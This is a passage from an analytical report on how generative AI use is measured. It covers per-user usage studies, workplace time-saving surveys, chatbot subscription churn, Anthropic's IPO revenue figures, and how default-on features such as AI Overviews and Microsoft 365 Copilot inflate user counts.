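*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, by Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), avoids much of this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour. The data cover about 12,000 people who used Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson had no record of anyone's first conversation, so they left out everyone who had used the product in the previous three months and treated the rest as new. They picked about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, to include enough heavy users to study. Tomlinson works for Microsoft, and Hicke did the research as an intern there.

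Researchers divided each Bing Copilot user's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Most habits barely changed. The length of people's sentences, a rough sign of how complex their requests were, rose by 6% to 10%. Average sentence length across all users rose about three times as much over the same period, and the difference between light and heavy users was about ten times as large as the increase within individuals.

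Most of the overall change in use came from newer users, who used the chatbot differently from the start. Even in their first conversations, heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than other users, so most of what distinguished them did not come from experience with the product.

The two studies cover different periods, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the growth within ChatGPT's cohorts. Messages per ChatGPT user were also flat for most of 2024 and began to rise only after the Copilot data end. Hicke and Tomlinson also looked at what people did on the days they used Copilot, so someone who used it more often but in the same way each time would show no change. An average can also stay flat when people change in opposite directions.

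The results for breadth of use also differ from OpenAI's. Bing Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects in the last part of their activity than in the first. OpenAI's count doubled over six months, but it includes every task a person has ever tried. Both results would occur if people experimented at first, then settled on a few favourite uses while occasionally trying something new. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that people may not discover better uses on their own and that products should help them find these uses.

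The same analysis of WildChat, a public collection of conversations that researchers often use to study chatbots, found that its typical user resembled only the heaviest Bing Copilot users. WildChat also contained many automated requests. Studies that rely on it are therefore likely to overstate how intensively most people use AI.

### Hours and tasks at work

Surveys of workers can measure use across all products, including the ones that employers provide. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, uses the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

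The data give little support for the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users rely on AI more heavily. Almost all the growth in assisted hours came from more people using AI. The survey's questions about time changed after August 2024, so the comparison for hours probably starts in November, when about 26% of workers used AI each week. Dividing hours by users gives about 16% of working time per weekly user both then and in mid-2026, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week, assuming that users work average hours. Bick and colleagues also found that average weekly hours of use were flat among people who used AI at work and rose only slightly for use outside work.

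New users tend to be lighter users and pull down the average use per user, which may hide some deepening among existing users. The average also rises when light users quit, so it can't show whether individual people are using the products more. The share of all work hours spent using generative AI avoids the second problem. It counts everyone who works, so a light user who stops lowers it.

Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saved 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier. That is about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. They ask people who used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users count as zero. The FRED Blog's figures for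 mid-2026 imply that weekly users save a little over two hours a week on average, or about 21 minutes for each hour of work with AI.

These estimates depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, and few would have timed it. The top answer also has no upper limit, so someone who saved five hours and someone who saved 15 would give the same answer. The value of the saved time depends on what people do with it.

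Bick and colleagues also measured how many of workers' tasks AI helps with. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a US government database, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. They asked these questions in four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers did 4.7 of the ten tasks on average.

AI use is widespread but shallow across tasks, as it is across occupations. For about 40% of tasks, more than a fifth of the people who did the task used AI for it, but that share exceeded half for only 2.8% of tasks. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody in the survey used AI to help with driving trucks or collecting biological samples from patients.

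Some occupations have much higher rates of AI use than any single task. The rate for computer and information research scientists, for example, is 87.3%. Workers count as users if they use AI for at least one task in their job. If a job has five tasks and a separately chosen random 30% of workers use AI for each, 83% will use it for at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). If the same 30% use it for all five, the occupation's rate is only 30%. Real occupations fall in between, because people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. A high rate for an occupation therefore doesn't mean that AI does most of the work in it, and the survey doesn't record how much of each task people hand over to AI.

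Work use looks more concentrated in chat records, where the ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, compared with only 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues attribute the gap to the software that sorts the conversations, which usually has no information about the user's occupation. It may therefore put a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper under the same task, "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall into that category, but only 2.4% of workers have jobs for which the government database lists that task.

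Workers with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, which fits Bick and colleagues' idea that people learn once and then find further uses. The people who started earliest may also be those who would have used it more anyway, as Hicke and Tomlinson found with Bing Copilot's heaviest users. Each wave of the survey covers different people, so it can't show whether a worker's use widens over time.

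## Subscriptions and revenue

People who pay for a chatbot every month probably value it more than people who use a free one, because subscribers could save money by cancelling. Most ChatGPT users don't pay.

### How many users pay

OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, including more than 50 million individual subscribers, according to DoNews. It also had more than nine million paying business users. Individual subscribers were therefore about 5.6% of weekly users, and all paying users about 6.6%. In December 2026, more than 100 million of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, or about 8.3%.

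OpenAI's December figure doesn't separate individuals from businesses. It should be compared with February's 6.6% if it includes business users, or with February's 5.6% if it covers only individuals. The paying share rose in both cases. Individuals were probably more likely to pay in December than in February, because their share could have stayed at 5.6% only if the 100 million included about 33 million business users, more than three and a half times as many as in February.

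Revenue may not have grown as fast as the number of paying users, since someone on ChatGPT's low-cost Go plan counts the same as someone on its most expensive plan.

A low paying share is also weak evidence that the other users don't value ChatGPT, since the free version may do everything they need.

According to Sacra, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026 and about 40 million smaller customers, and the smaller ones supplied 26% of its revenue. Each smaller customer therefore spent about $230 on average, close to the $240 that a $20 monthly subscription costs over a year. If the 40 million include everyone who paid at any time in those 12 months, fewer were paying on any one date, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 100 million.

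### How long subscribers keep paying

Earnest Analytics, which tracks credit card payments, found that over 89% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after one quarter and 74% after three. Anthropic kept nearly 85% of its paying customers after one quarter. Most other AI tools kept only 20% to 40% of theirs after three quarters.

Earnest's earlier data showed smaller differences between the best-known assistants and lower retention for ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* lists Earnest's estimates, which The Wall Street Journal published in January 2025. After six months, an estimated 71% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers were still paying, compared with 62% for Claude Pro, 60% for Gemini Advanced, 49% for the search assistant Perplexity and 47% for the companion service Character.AI.

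Comparing figures for six and nine months requires a common unit. If a service loses a share c of its subscribers every month, the share that remains after a year is

(1 − c)^12

and the yearly churn is one minus that. A service that loses 5% a month loses 46% in a year. Multiplying 5% by 12 would give 60%, which is too high because each month's loss applies to fewer people. Going the other way, a service that keeps a share R of its subscribers after m months has an average monthly churn of 1 − R^(1/m).

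| Service | Share still paying | Average monthly churn | Share left after a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Earnest Analytics) | 74% after nine months | 3.3% | 67% |
| ChatGPT Plus, January 2025 report | 71% after six months | 5.5% | 50% |
| Claude Pro, January 2025 report | 62% after six months | 7.7% | 38% |
| Gemini Advanced, January 2025 report | 60% after six months | 8.2% | 36% |
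| Perplexity Pro, January 2025 report | 49% after six months | 11% | 24% |
| Character.AI, January 2025 report | 47% after six months | 12% | 22% |
| Most other AI tools (Earnest Analytics) | 20% to 40% after nine months | 10% to 16% | 12% to 29% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that churn never slows. In practice, the least committed subscribers leave first. ChatGPT lost about 11% of its paying customers in the first quarter and then about 9% of the remainder in each of the next two quarters.

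Moore and Moore's 12-month retention figure for paying ChatGPT users, 68%, is almost exactly what Earnest's nine-month figure implies, while their 57% for Gemini is far above the 36% in the table. Slowing churn may explain much of the Gemini gap, but Gemini also improved during 2025, and the two sets of figures come from different panels.

Earnest reports higher retention for ChatGPT at nine months than at six, so the two results must come from different customers or different methods, unless many lapsed subscribers came back.

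### People who pay for two assistants

Some subscribers who drop one chatbot keep paying for another. Of the 2,439 Americans in YipitData's panel of e-mailed receipts who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 24.7% paid only for Claude six months later and 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept 72.5% of the group, so about 67.5% still paid for both and fewer than 3% had dropped both.

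Nine in ten of the dual subscribers who left ChatGPT still paid for an AI assistant. Subscribing to Claude may not have caused them to leave, since people already unhappy with ChatGPT are more likely to try a rival. Dual subscribers are also so few that including them lowers the panel's six-month retention for ChatGPT only from 80.4% to 80.0%.

YipitData's method probably overstates retention. The company counts anyone who subscribed directly as still paying for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, so someone whose cancellation e-mail never reached the panel would count as a paying customer for months.

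### AI apps and streaming services

Subscribers to AI phone apps seem to leave faster than subscribers to other apps. RevenueCat, whose software manages subscriptions for app makers, compared the two groups in its 2026 *State of Subscription Apps* report, which covers more than 115,000 apps and $16 billion in revenue. According to AI Productivity's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster*, AI apps convert a larger share of users into payers and earn 41% more from each one, but lose them 30% faster. The heaviest losses come between the third and sixth months.

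The 30% is a relative difference, so if an ordinary app lost 10% of its subscribers a month, a comparable AI app would lose 13%. After a year, the ordinary app would have 28% of its original subscribers left and the AI app would have 19%.

AI Productivity, a site that reviews AI tools, concludes that this churn can wipe out the extra revenue. That depends on what the 41% measures. If it measures monthly revenue per subscriber, AI apps can keep some of their advantage. At a constant monthly churn rate c, a subscriber stays for an average of 1 ÷ c months, so an ordinary app that charges $10 a month and loses 10% of its subscribers each month earns $100 from each. An AI app that charges 41% more and loses 13% earns about $108, or 8% more. If the 41% already covers everything a subscriber pays before leaving, it accounts for churn and AI apps keep the whole advantage.

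App age may explain some of the difference in churn. Apps launched before 2020 still earn 69% of all subscription revenue in RevenueCat's data, and most AI apps are much newer. Older apps have more long-standing subscribers, who rarely leave, so a comparison of all subscribers would show lower churn for older apps even if new customers cancelled at the same rate in both groups.

Streaming is a useful comparison for ChatGPT because people pay for both monthly and can cancel at any time. Antenna, a research firm that tracks American streaming subscriptions, has put average churn at about 5% a month in recent years and Netflix's at about 2%. At those rates, the average service would keep 54% of its subscribers after a year and Netflix 78%. YipitData's figure of 80% retention over six months means that ChatGPT lost just under 4% of its subscribers a month.

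ChatGPT's true churn rate is probably closer to the streaming average than YipitData's figures are, because YipitData misses some cancellations and counts people who left and returned within six months as retained, whereas a monthly churn rate includes every cancellation. So ChatGPT seems to keep paying customers about as well as a typical streaming service and less well than Netflix. Most other AI tools do much worse than ChatGPT or a typical streaming service.

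### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the first detailed accounts published by a leading AI company. American regulators require this document before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. The figures are more reliable than those in a press release because a company can be liable for false statements in the filing, but the accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

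Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold from 2023 to 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and about twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The table adds quarterly figures from the first amendment to the IPO filing, which Rijo describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Subtracting the published quarters from the yearly and half-yearly totals gives the figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

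| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter in both dollar and percentage terms. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Customers' extra usage therefore added about $6 billion.

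OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from press reports and executives' statements. Its revenue was reportedly about $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025, and its finance chief, Friar, said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about two and a half times OpenAI's for all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets.

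Accounting choices widen the gap between the two companies. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It counts everything the customer pays as revenue, then records the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts OpenAI's share at about 20 cents of each dollar. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company is the main supplier.

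Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those sales, leaving out their share would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about 10%. That is a significant correction to the revenue figure, but it would barely change a growth rate of more than 1,000% a year.

### Run-rate revenue

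Recognised revenue is what a company earned during a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Willison (2026) notes that companies typically multiply the latest month's revenue by 12 and that Anthropic regularly includes run-rate figures in its announcements.

Anthropic uses a more detailed formula, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

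run-rate revenue = (usage fees in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

A company with $100 million in usage fees over 28 days and $50 million in monthly subscriptions would have a run-rate of $1.3 billion plus $0.6 billion, or $1.9 billion.

Anthropic's run-rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was about $68 billion. The run-rate is higher because revenue was growing, and the run-rate reflects October alone while the quarterly figure averages July, August and September.

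Run-rates a month apart can give very different impressions of growth. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's was about $71 billion at the end of September, 5% above the annualised quarter, and that it then rose 14% in October. Growth of 14% a month would make it nearly five times as large after a year, while 5% a month would not double it. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply, and that holidays can affect the figure. The company calculates run-rates from internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

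A run-rate can be far above or below a company's revenue over a longer period. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, which was a fair measure of its revenue that December. But it was roughly twice the company's revenue for 2025 and less than a third of its revenue in the next nine months.

Annualized growth rates cause similar confusion. *Meet the Father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the business grew 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 alone. But that quarter's revenue was 2.3 times the previous quarter's. The 80-fold figure makes sense only as an annual rate. Anthropic's run-rate roughly tripled, from $9 billion to $30 billion, between the end of 2025 and early April, and a business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

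### Net revenue retention

Net revenue retention compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. If customers who paid $10 million last year pay $12 million this year, net revenue retention is 120%. The calculation excludes customers who joined during the year and counts those who left as paying nothing.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September 2026, in both its October filing and the first November amendment. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated between 140% and 170%, which it described as conservative. Companies differ in which customers and months they include in this measure. If Anthropic's figure covers all its customers and compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025, existing customers' quarterly spending rose from $1.38 billion to about $12.4 billion.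 They would account for almost three quarters of its third-quarter revenue, and customers who joined within the year would account for the rest.

Lorica points out that the high figure reflects customers who started small. A firm that gave Claude to five programmers in 2025 and to 45 a year later would increase its spending ninefold. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been on general sale for only a few months in September 2025, so many of the starting customers were probably testing it.

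Net revenue retention can exceed 100% even when most customers leave. Suppose ten customers each pay $1,000 a month, and a year later six have left and the other four each pay $22,500. Monthly revenue has risen from $10,000 to $90,000, so net revenue retention is 900%. *Gross revenue retention* counts losses but not increases, so it cannot exceed 100%. In this example it is 40%.

Anthropic's net figure is bound to fall as its starting groups grow. Existing customers would have to pay about $610 billion a year to increase their spending ninefold again from the third quarter's annual pace of $68 billion.

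### Time to $10 billion in revenue

When it announced that it had raised $13 billion, Anthropic (2025) described itself as the fastest-growing technology company in history. Its run-rate revenue had risen from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. The table shows the first calendar year in which each company's revenue passed $10 billion. The figures for Google, Amazon and Facebook come from their annual reports.

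| Company | First year above $10 billion | Revenue that year | Years since its main product opened | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2006 | $10.6 billion | 8 | 8 |
| Amazon | 2006 | $10.7 billion | 11 | 12 |
| Facebook | 2014 | $12.5 billion | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $13 billion | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | 3 | 5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were much faster when measured from the launches of ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude in 2023. Measured from its founding in 2015, OpenAI took as long as Facebook. OpenAI spent its first years as a research organisation with little to sell, so the launch date is fairer for measuring how quickly customers took up the product. But the earlier years were also part of developing it.

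Adjusted for inflation since 2006, Google's $10 billion would be roughly $16 billion today. The adjustment makes little difference to the comparison with Anthropic, which passed both $10 billion and $16 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

Google and Facebook also had less reason to charge early. An extra search or user cost them very little, so both could build a large audience first and sell advertising to it later. Chatbots cost more to run, and both AI companies introduced paid plans within months of launch, which partly explains why their revenue grew so quickly.

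Most revenue from AI products comes from the people or organisations that use them. This makes it more direct evidence of what those customers think the product is worth than Google's and Facebook's revenue, which came from advertisers and reflected what users' attention was worth to other companies.

### Consumer and business revenue

OpenAI earns most of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses according to Patience and 85% according to InterCapital. The filing is consistent with both estimates, because customers who spend less than $100,000 a year supply 26% of Anthropic's revenue and some of them are small companies.

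A rough calculation also supports the estimate for OpenAI. If its 50 million individual subscribers in February 2026 had all paid $20 a month, the total would have been $12 billion a year, or about 60% of a $20 billion run-rate. The actual total would be lower if many were on the cheaper Go plan and higher if many were on more expensive plans.

Consumer revenue is better evidence than business revenue that users value a product, because the person who pays also uses it and can cancel. In a business, a manager may buy accounts for staff who never asked for them, and some employers set targets for AI spending. Business revenue shows that a buyer expected the product to be worth its price, but that expectation may be well informed or a guess.

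Many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end, according to Lorica. Revenue from usage can therefore fall as fast as it rose, which is a risk for investors, but this freedom also makes continued spending better evidence that customers find the products valuable. Axios warned in June that businesses might rebel against the cost of AI. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, so if some businesses did cut back, other customers more than made up for it.

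Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that employers spend little on office workers who don't write code, an average of less than $75 a month each on Claude's enterprise plan. Lorica warns that programmers may not be typical of later customers. When software becomes cheaper to write, a company may write more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims.

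### A few large customers

According to Sacra, 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. They made up about 0.03% of its customers but paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, although no single customer accounted for more than 10%.

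Revenue this concentrated can grow quickly without many people using the product more. If the five largest customers doubled their spending and nobody else changed theirs, Anthropic's revenue would rise by 25%. Growth in the number of large customers is better evidence of broad demand. According to Ehsan, that number rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

Some of Anthropic's customers build products on Claude, such as customer-service bots and coding tools, and sell them. Their payments to Anthropic show real demand only if their own customers pay enough to cover that cost. A start-up that sells its product at a loss and pays for Claude with investors' money adds to Anthropic's revenue only until that money runs out.

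Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud sales. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of their cloud growth would exist without the investment. The arrangement doesn't directly inflate Anthropic's own revenue, because Anthropic spends that money rather than earning it.

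Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion. These customers wanted the product enough to pay for it, but Anthropic may lose the revenue as it closes their accounts.

### Prices below cost

In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, so investors covered almost two thirds of its costs. Sales at those prices were weak evidence that customers would pay the full cost, because a company can increase sales by charging less than its product costs to supply.

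In the first half of 2026 the operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and investors covered only about 4% of costs. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That spending includes training new models, so by then customers as a group were paying more than the computing cost of answering their requests.

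Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not show that it was selling below cost again.

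An average for the whole company can still hide losses on particular customers. A subscriber who uses an AI agent all day may cost far more than the fixed monthly fee, while another hardly uses the product. AI Productivity reports that RevenueCat therefore expects apps to combine subscriptions with usage charges, although only about 10% do so now. If companies raise prices for their heaviest users or limit what a subscription includes, some subscribers who now renew will probably cancel.

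Falling prices, by contrast, make revenue understate growth in use. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who moved to the new model would have to give it two-thirds more work to spend the same amount. Customers switch to new models quickly, since models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Many customers were therefore getting more work done per dollar than earlier in the year.

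## AI features added to products people already use

AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above some search results, has the largest user total in generative AI. It had more than two billion users in October 2025, according to Moomoo's *Alphabet Q3 2025 earnings conference call*, an AI-generated summary of Alphabet's call with investors. ChatGPT had fewer than a billion weekly users at the time. People had to open ChatGPT to use it, whereas they could come across AI Overviews while searching Google.

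### How default use enters the statistics

A company that adds an AI feature to an existing product must decide who counts as a user of the feature. Suppose an e-mail program with two billion users adds automatic summaries and a button that opens a chatbot. A month later, the company's records might look like this.

| Test for being a user | People who pass, per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature in their account | 1,000 | 2 billion |
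| Received at least one summary | 700 | 1.4 billion |
| Clicked on a summary or the button | 250 | 500 million |
| Typed a request | 100 | 200 million |
| Typed requests in at least three different weeks | 40 | 80 million |

All five totals are accurate, though the largest is 25 times the smallest. If the company announces 1.4 billion users, news reports may print that figure beside ChatGPT's. But OpenAI counts people as active only if they sent a message, and by that measure the company has 200 million users.

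If only 5% of a product's two billion users try a feature in a month, the feature reaches 100 million people. ChatGPT took between two and eleven months to reach that total. The product's owner can also add millions of users overnight by switching the feature on in another country.

Default use affects retention figures too. A person who searches Google every week counts as an AI Overviews user as long as Google keeps showing summaries, whether or not they read them. A retention curve for the feature would mostly measure how many people keep using Google Search.

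The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that surveys, by contrast, may undercount AI use because they miss AI built into other tools. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025 and found that 58% had made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. In a Pew survey from about the same time, 34% of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT. Many people were therefore receiving AI answers without ever having used ChatGPT.

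### How much choice people have

Companies give people different amounts of choice about using a new AI feature. The table lists the arrangements from most choice to least.

| Arrangement | Examples | How to avoid the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Ask YouTube; AI Mode when Google launched it | Do nothing |
| On by default, with an off switch | Copilot in Windows; Gemini in Gmail | Find the setting or remove the app |
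| On by default, with no off switch | AI Overviews; the Meta AI button in WhatsApp | Ignore it or use another product |
| Bundled with a price rise | Copilot in Microsoft 365 home plans; Gemini in Google Workspace | Find a cheaper plan, if there is one, or cancel |

The way people reach an AI feature can change. AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers like a chatbot, began as an experiment that people had to sign up for and then became a separate tab. By July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's chief executive in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). He also said that Google had recently joined AI Mode and AI Overviews into "one seamless Search experience". He did not define an AI Mode user. If the total includes everyone who types a follow-up question beneath an AI Overview, some of them may not know that they have used AI Mode, though typing a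 question is still better evidence of interest than seeing a summary.

### Opt-in features

Ask YouTube lets people ask a chatbot about the video they are watching. Pichai reported that more than 140 million people "engaged with" it on video pages in June 2026. He also said over 1.7 billion people watched World Cup videos on YouTube during the tournament, which ran from 11 June to 19 July. YouTube's whole audience must be at least that large, so at most about 8% of it used the feature in June. The share among people who had the feature was probably higher, because Google may not have offered it in every country or on every video.

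That is a low share but a large number of people, and they had to do something to be counted. This count is better evidence of demand than one many times larger that includes everyone who was shown a summary.

### Features with an off switch

Microsoft has put an icon for Copilot, its AI assistant, on the Windows taskbar, and since 2024 PC makers have added a Copilot key to many keyboards. Users can remove the app. In October 2025 Microsoft said that 900 million people a month used AI features in its products and that 150 million used its own Copilots, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q1 FY 2026*. Only one in six of the people Microsoft counted as using AI used a Copilot, even though the Copilots include tools for programmers and office workers as well as the Windows assistant. The 900 million figure is a poor guide to how many people use an assistant.

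Google has been replacing Google Assistant, the older voice assistant on Android phones, with Gemini. Someone who has asked their phone to set a timer every morning for years could become a daily Gemini user without changing any habit. It is unclear from Pichai's remarks whether Google counts such requests. If it does, that would help explain why Google's total for Gemini is higher than Sensor Tower's estimate.

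Gemini's daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, according to Pichai. Its monthly users slightly more than doubled, from 450 million to 950 million, so its daily-to-monthly ratio rose by about two-fifths. More people may have found a regular use for Gemini, Google may have moved more people to it who already talked to their phones every day, or both. A count of users who type requests in the app itself would help to separate these explanations.

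A feature can be hard to refuse even when it has an off switch. Gmail has one setting, "smart features", that controls both Gemini's summaries and older tools such as the sorting of messages into tabs. People who dislike the summaries may leave the setting on to keep the tabs.

### Features with no off switch

When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, it provided no setting to turn them off. Users could choose a "Web" filter that showed only links, but had to choose it again for each search.

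Even when people can't refuse a feature, their behavior may show how they respond to it. In Pew's records, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with an AI summary and 15% of visits to a page without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without. People may have clicked less because the summary answered their question. But Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of search, such as full questions, and those searches may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

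Pichai said in October 2026 that Google search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years and credited AI, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This growth suggests that people find the summaries useful, although some may be searching again after a poor answer, and a conversation in AI Mode could turn one search into several queries. Advertisers did not increase their spending to match, since growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third.

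WhatsApp users have been unable to remove the Meta AI button, but they can ignore it. Meta counted a billion monthly users of the assistant in May 2025, when about 3.4 billion people used at least one of its apps every day, so fewer than 30% of its audience used Meta AI in a month. The share was higher among people who had access, because Meta had not yet launched the assistant everywhere. Meta probably didn't count everyone who saw the button, or the total would have been much larger. But it also put the assistant in the apps' search bars, so some of the billion may have been looking for a friend or a photo.

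### The Microsoft 365 price rise

When a company adds an AI feature to a subscription and raises the price, customers who get the feature by default also pay for it. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, in Australia. At each customer's next renewal, the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. These figures come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the October 2025 announcement of a lawsuit by the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator.

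Microsoft wrote to about 2.7 million customers whose plans renewed automatically. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft's two e-mails and a blog post gave them only two choices, to accept Copilot at the higher price or to cancel. Customers could also move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but Microsoft showed this option only to people who had already clicked "Cancel subscription". The regulator told the court that this "minimised the number of consumers opting out", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

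In November 2025 Microsoft apologised by e-mail for not being clearer. It offered to refund the difference in price to customers who moved to the Classic plan by 31 December, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Refunds*. The refund covered only the period from a customer's first renewal after 30 November 2024. The ACCC welcomed the offer but said it did not settle the case and continued to seek penalties and compensation.

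Microsoft is contesting the claim. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, reports that the company admits its e-mails and blog post did not mention the Classic plan. Microsoft argues that subscribers expect software to change, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. It also points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025 that did mention the plan. Maddocks expects the court to find these arguments difficult to accept, because the renewal e-mails described customers' choices but left out the cheapest one. The case was undecided in July 2026, and news outlets had reported no judgment by early December.

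If all 2.7 million customers renewed at the higher price, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit to the company, or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of turnover during the breach. Three times the extra payments would be at least A$324 million for one year. The actual benefit is probably smaller, since some customers would have stayed on the more expensive plan even if they had known about the cheaper one.

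The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into the same Microsoft 365 price rise on 29 July 2026, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for the Classic version, which Microsoft no longer offers to new customers. PlayGround.ru's *Италия начала расследование против Microsoft* reports that Italy's competition authority has also begun an investigation.

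Google similarly added Gemini to the standard plans of Google Workspace, its office software for businesses, in January 2025. It also raised the price of one common plan from $12 to $14 a month per user. Customers who had been paying $20 extra for Gemini saved money, while those who hadn't bought it paid $2 more.

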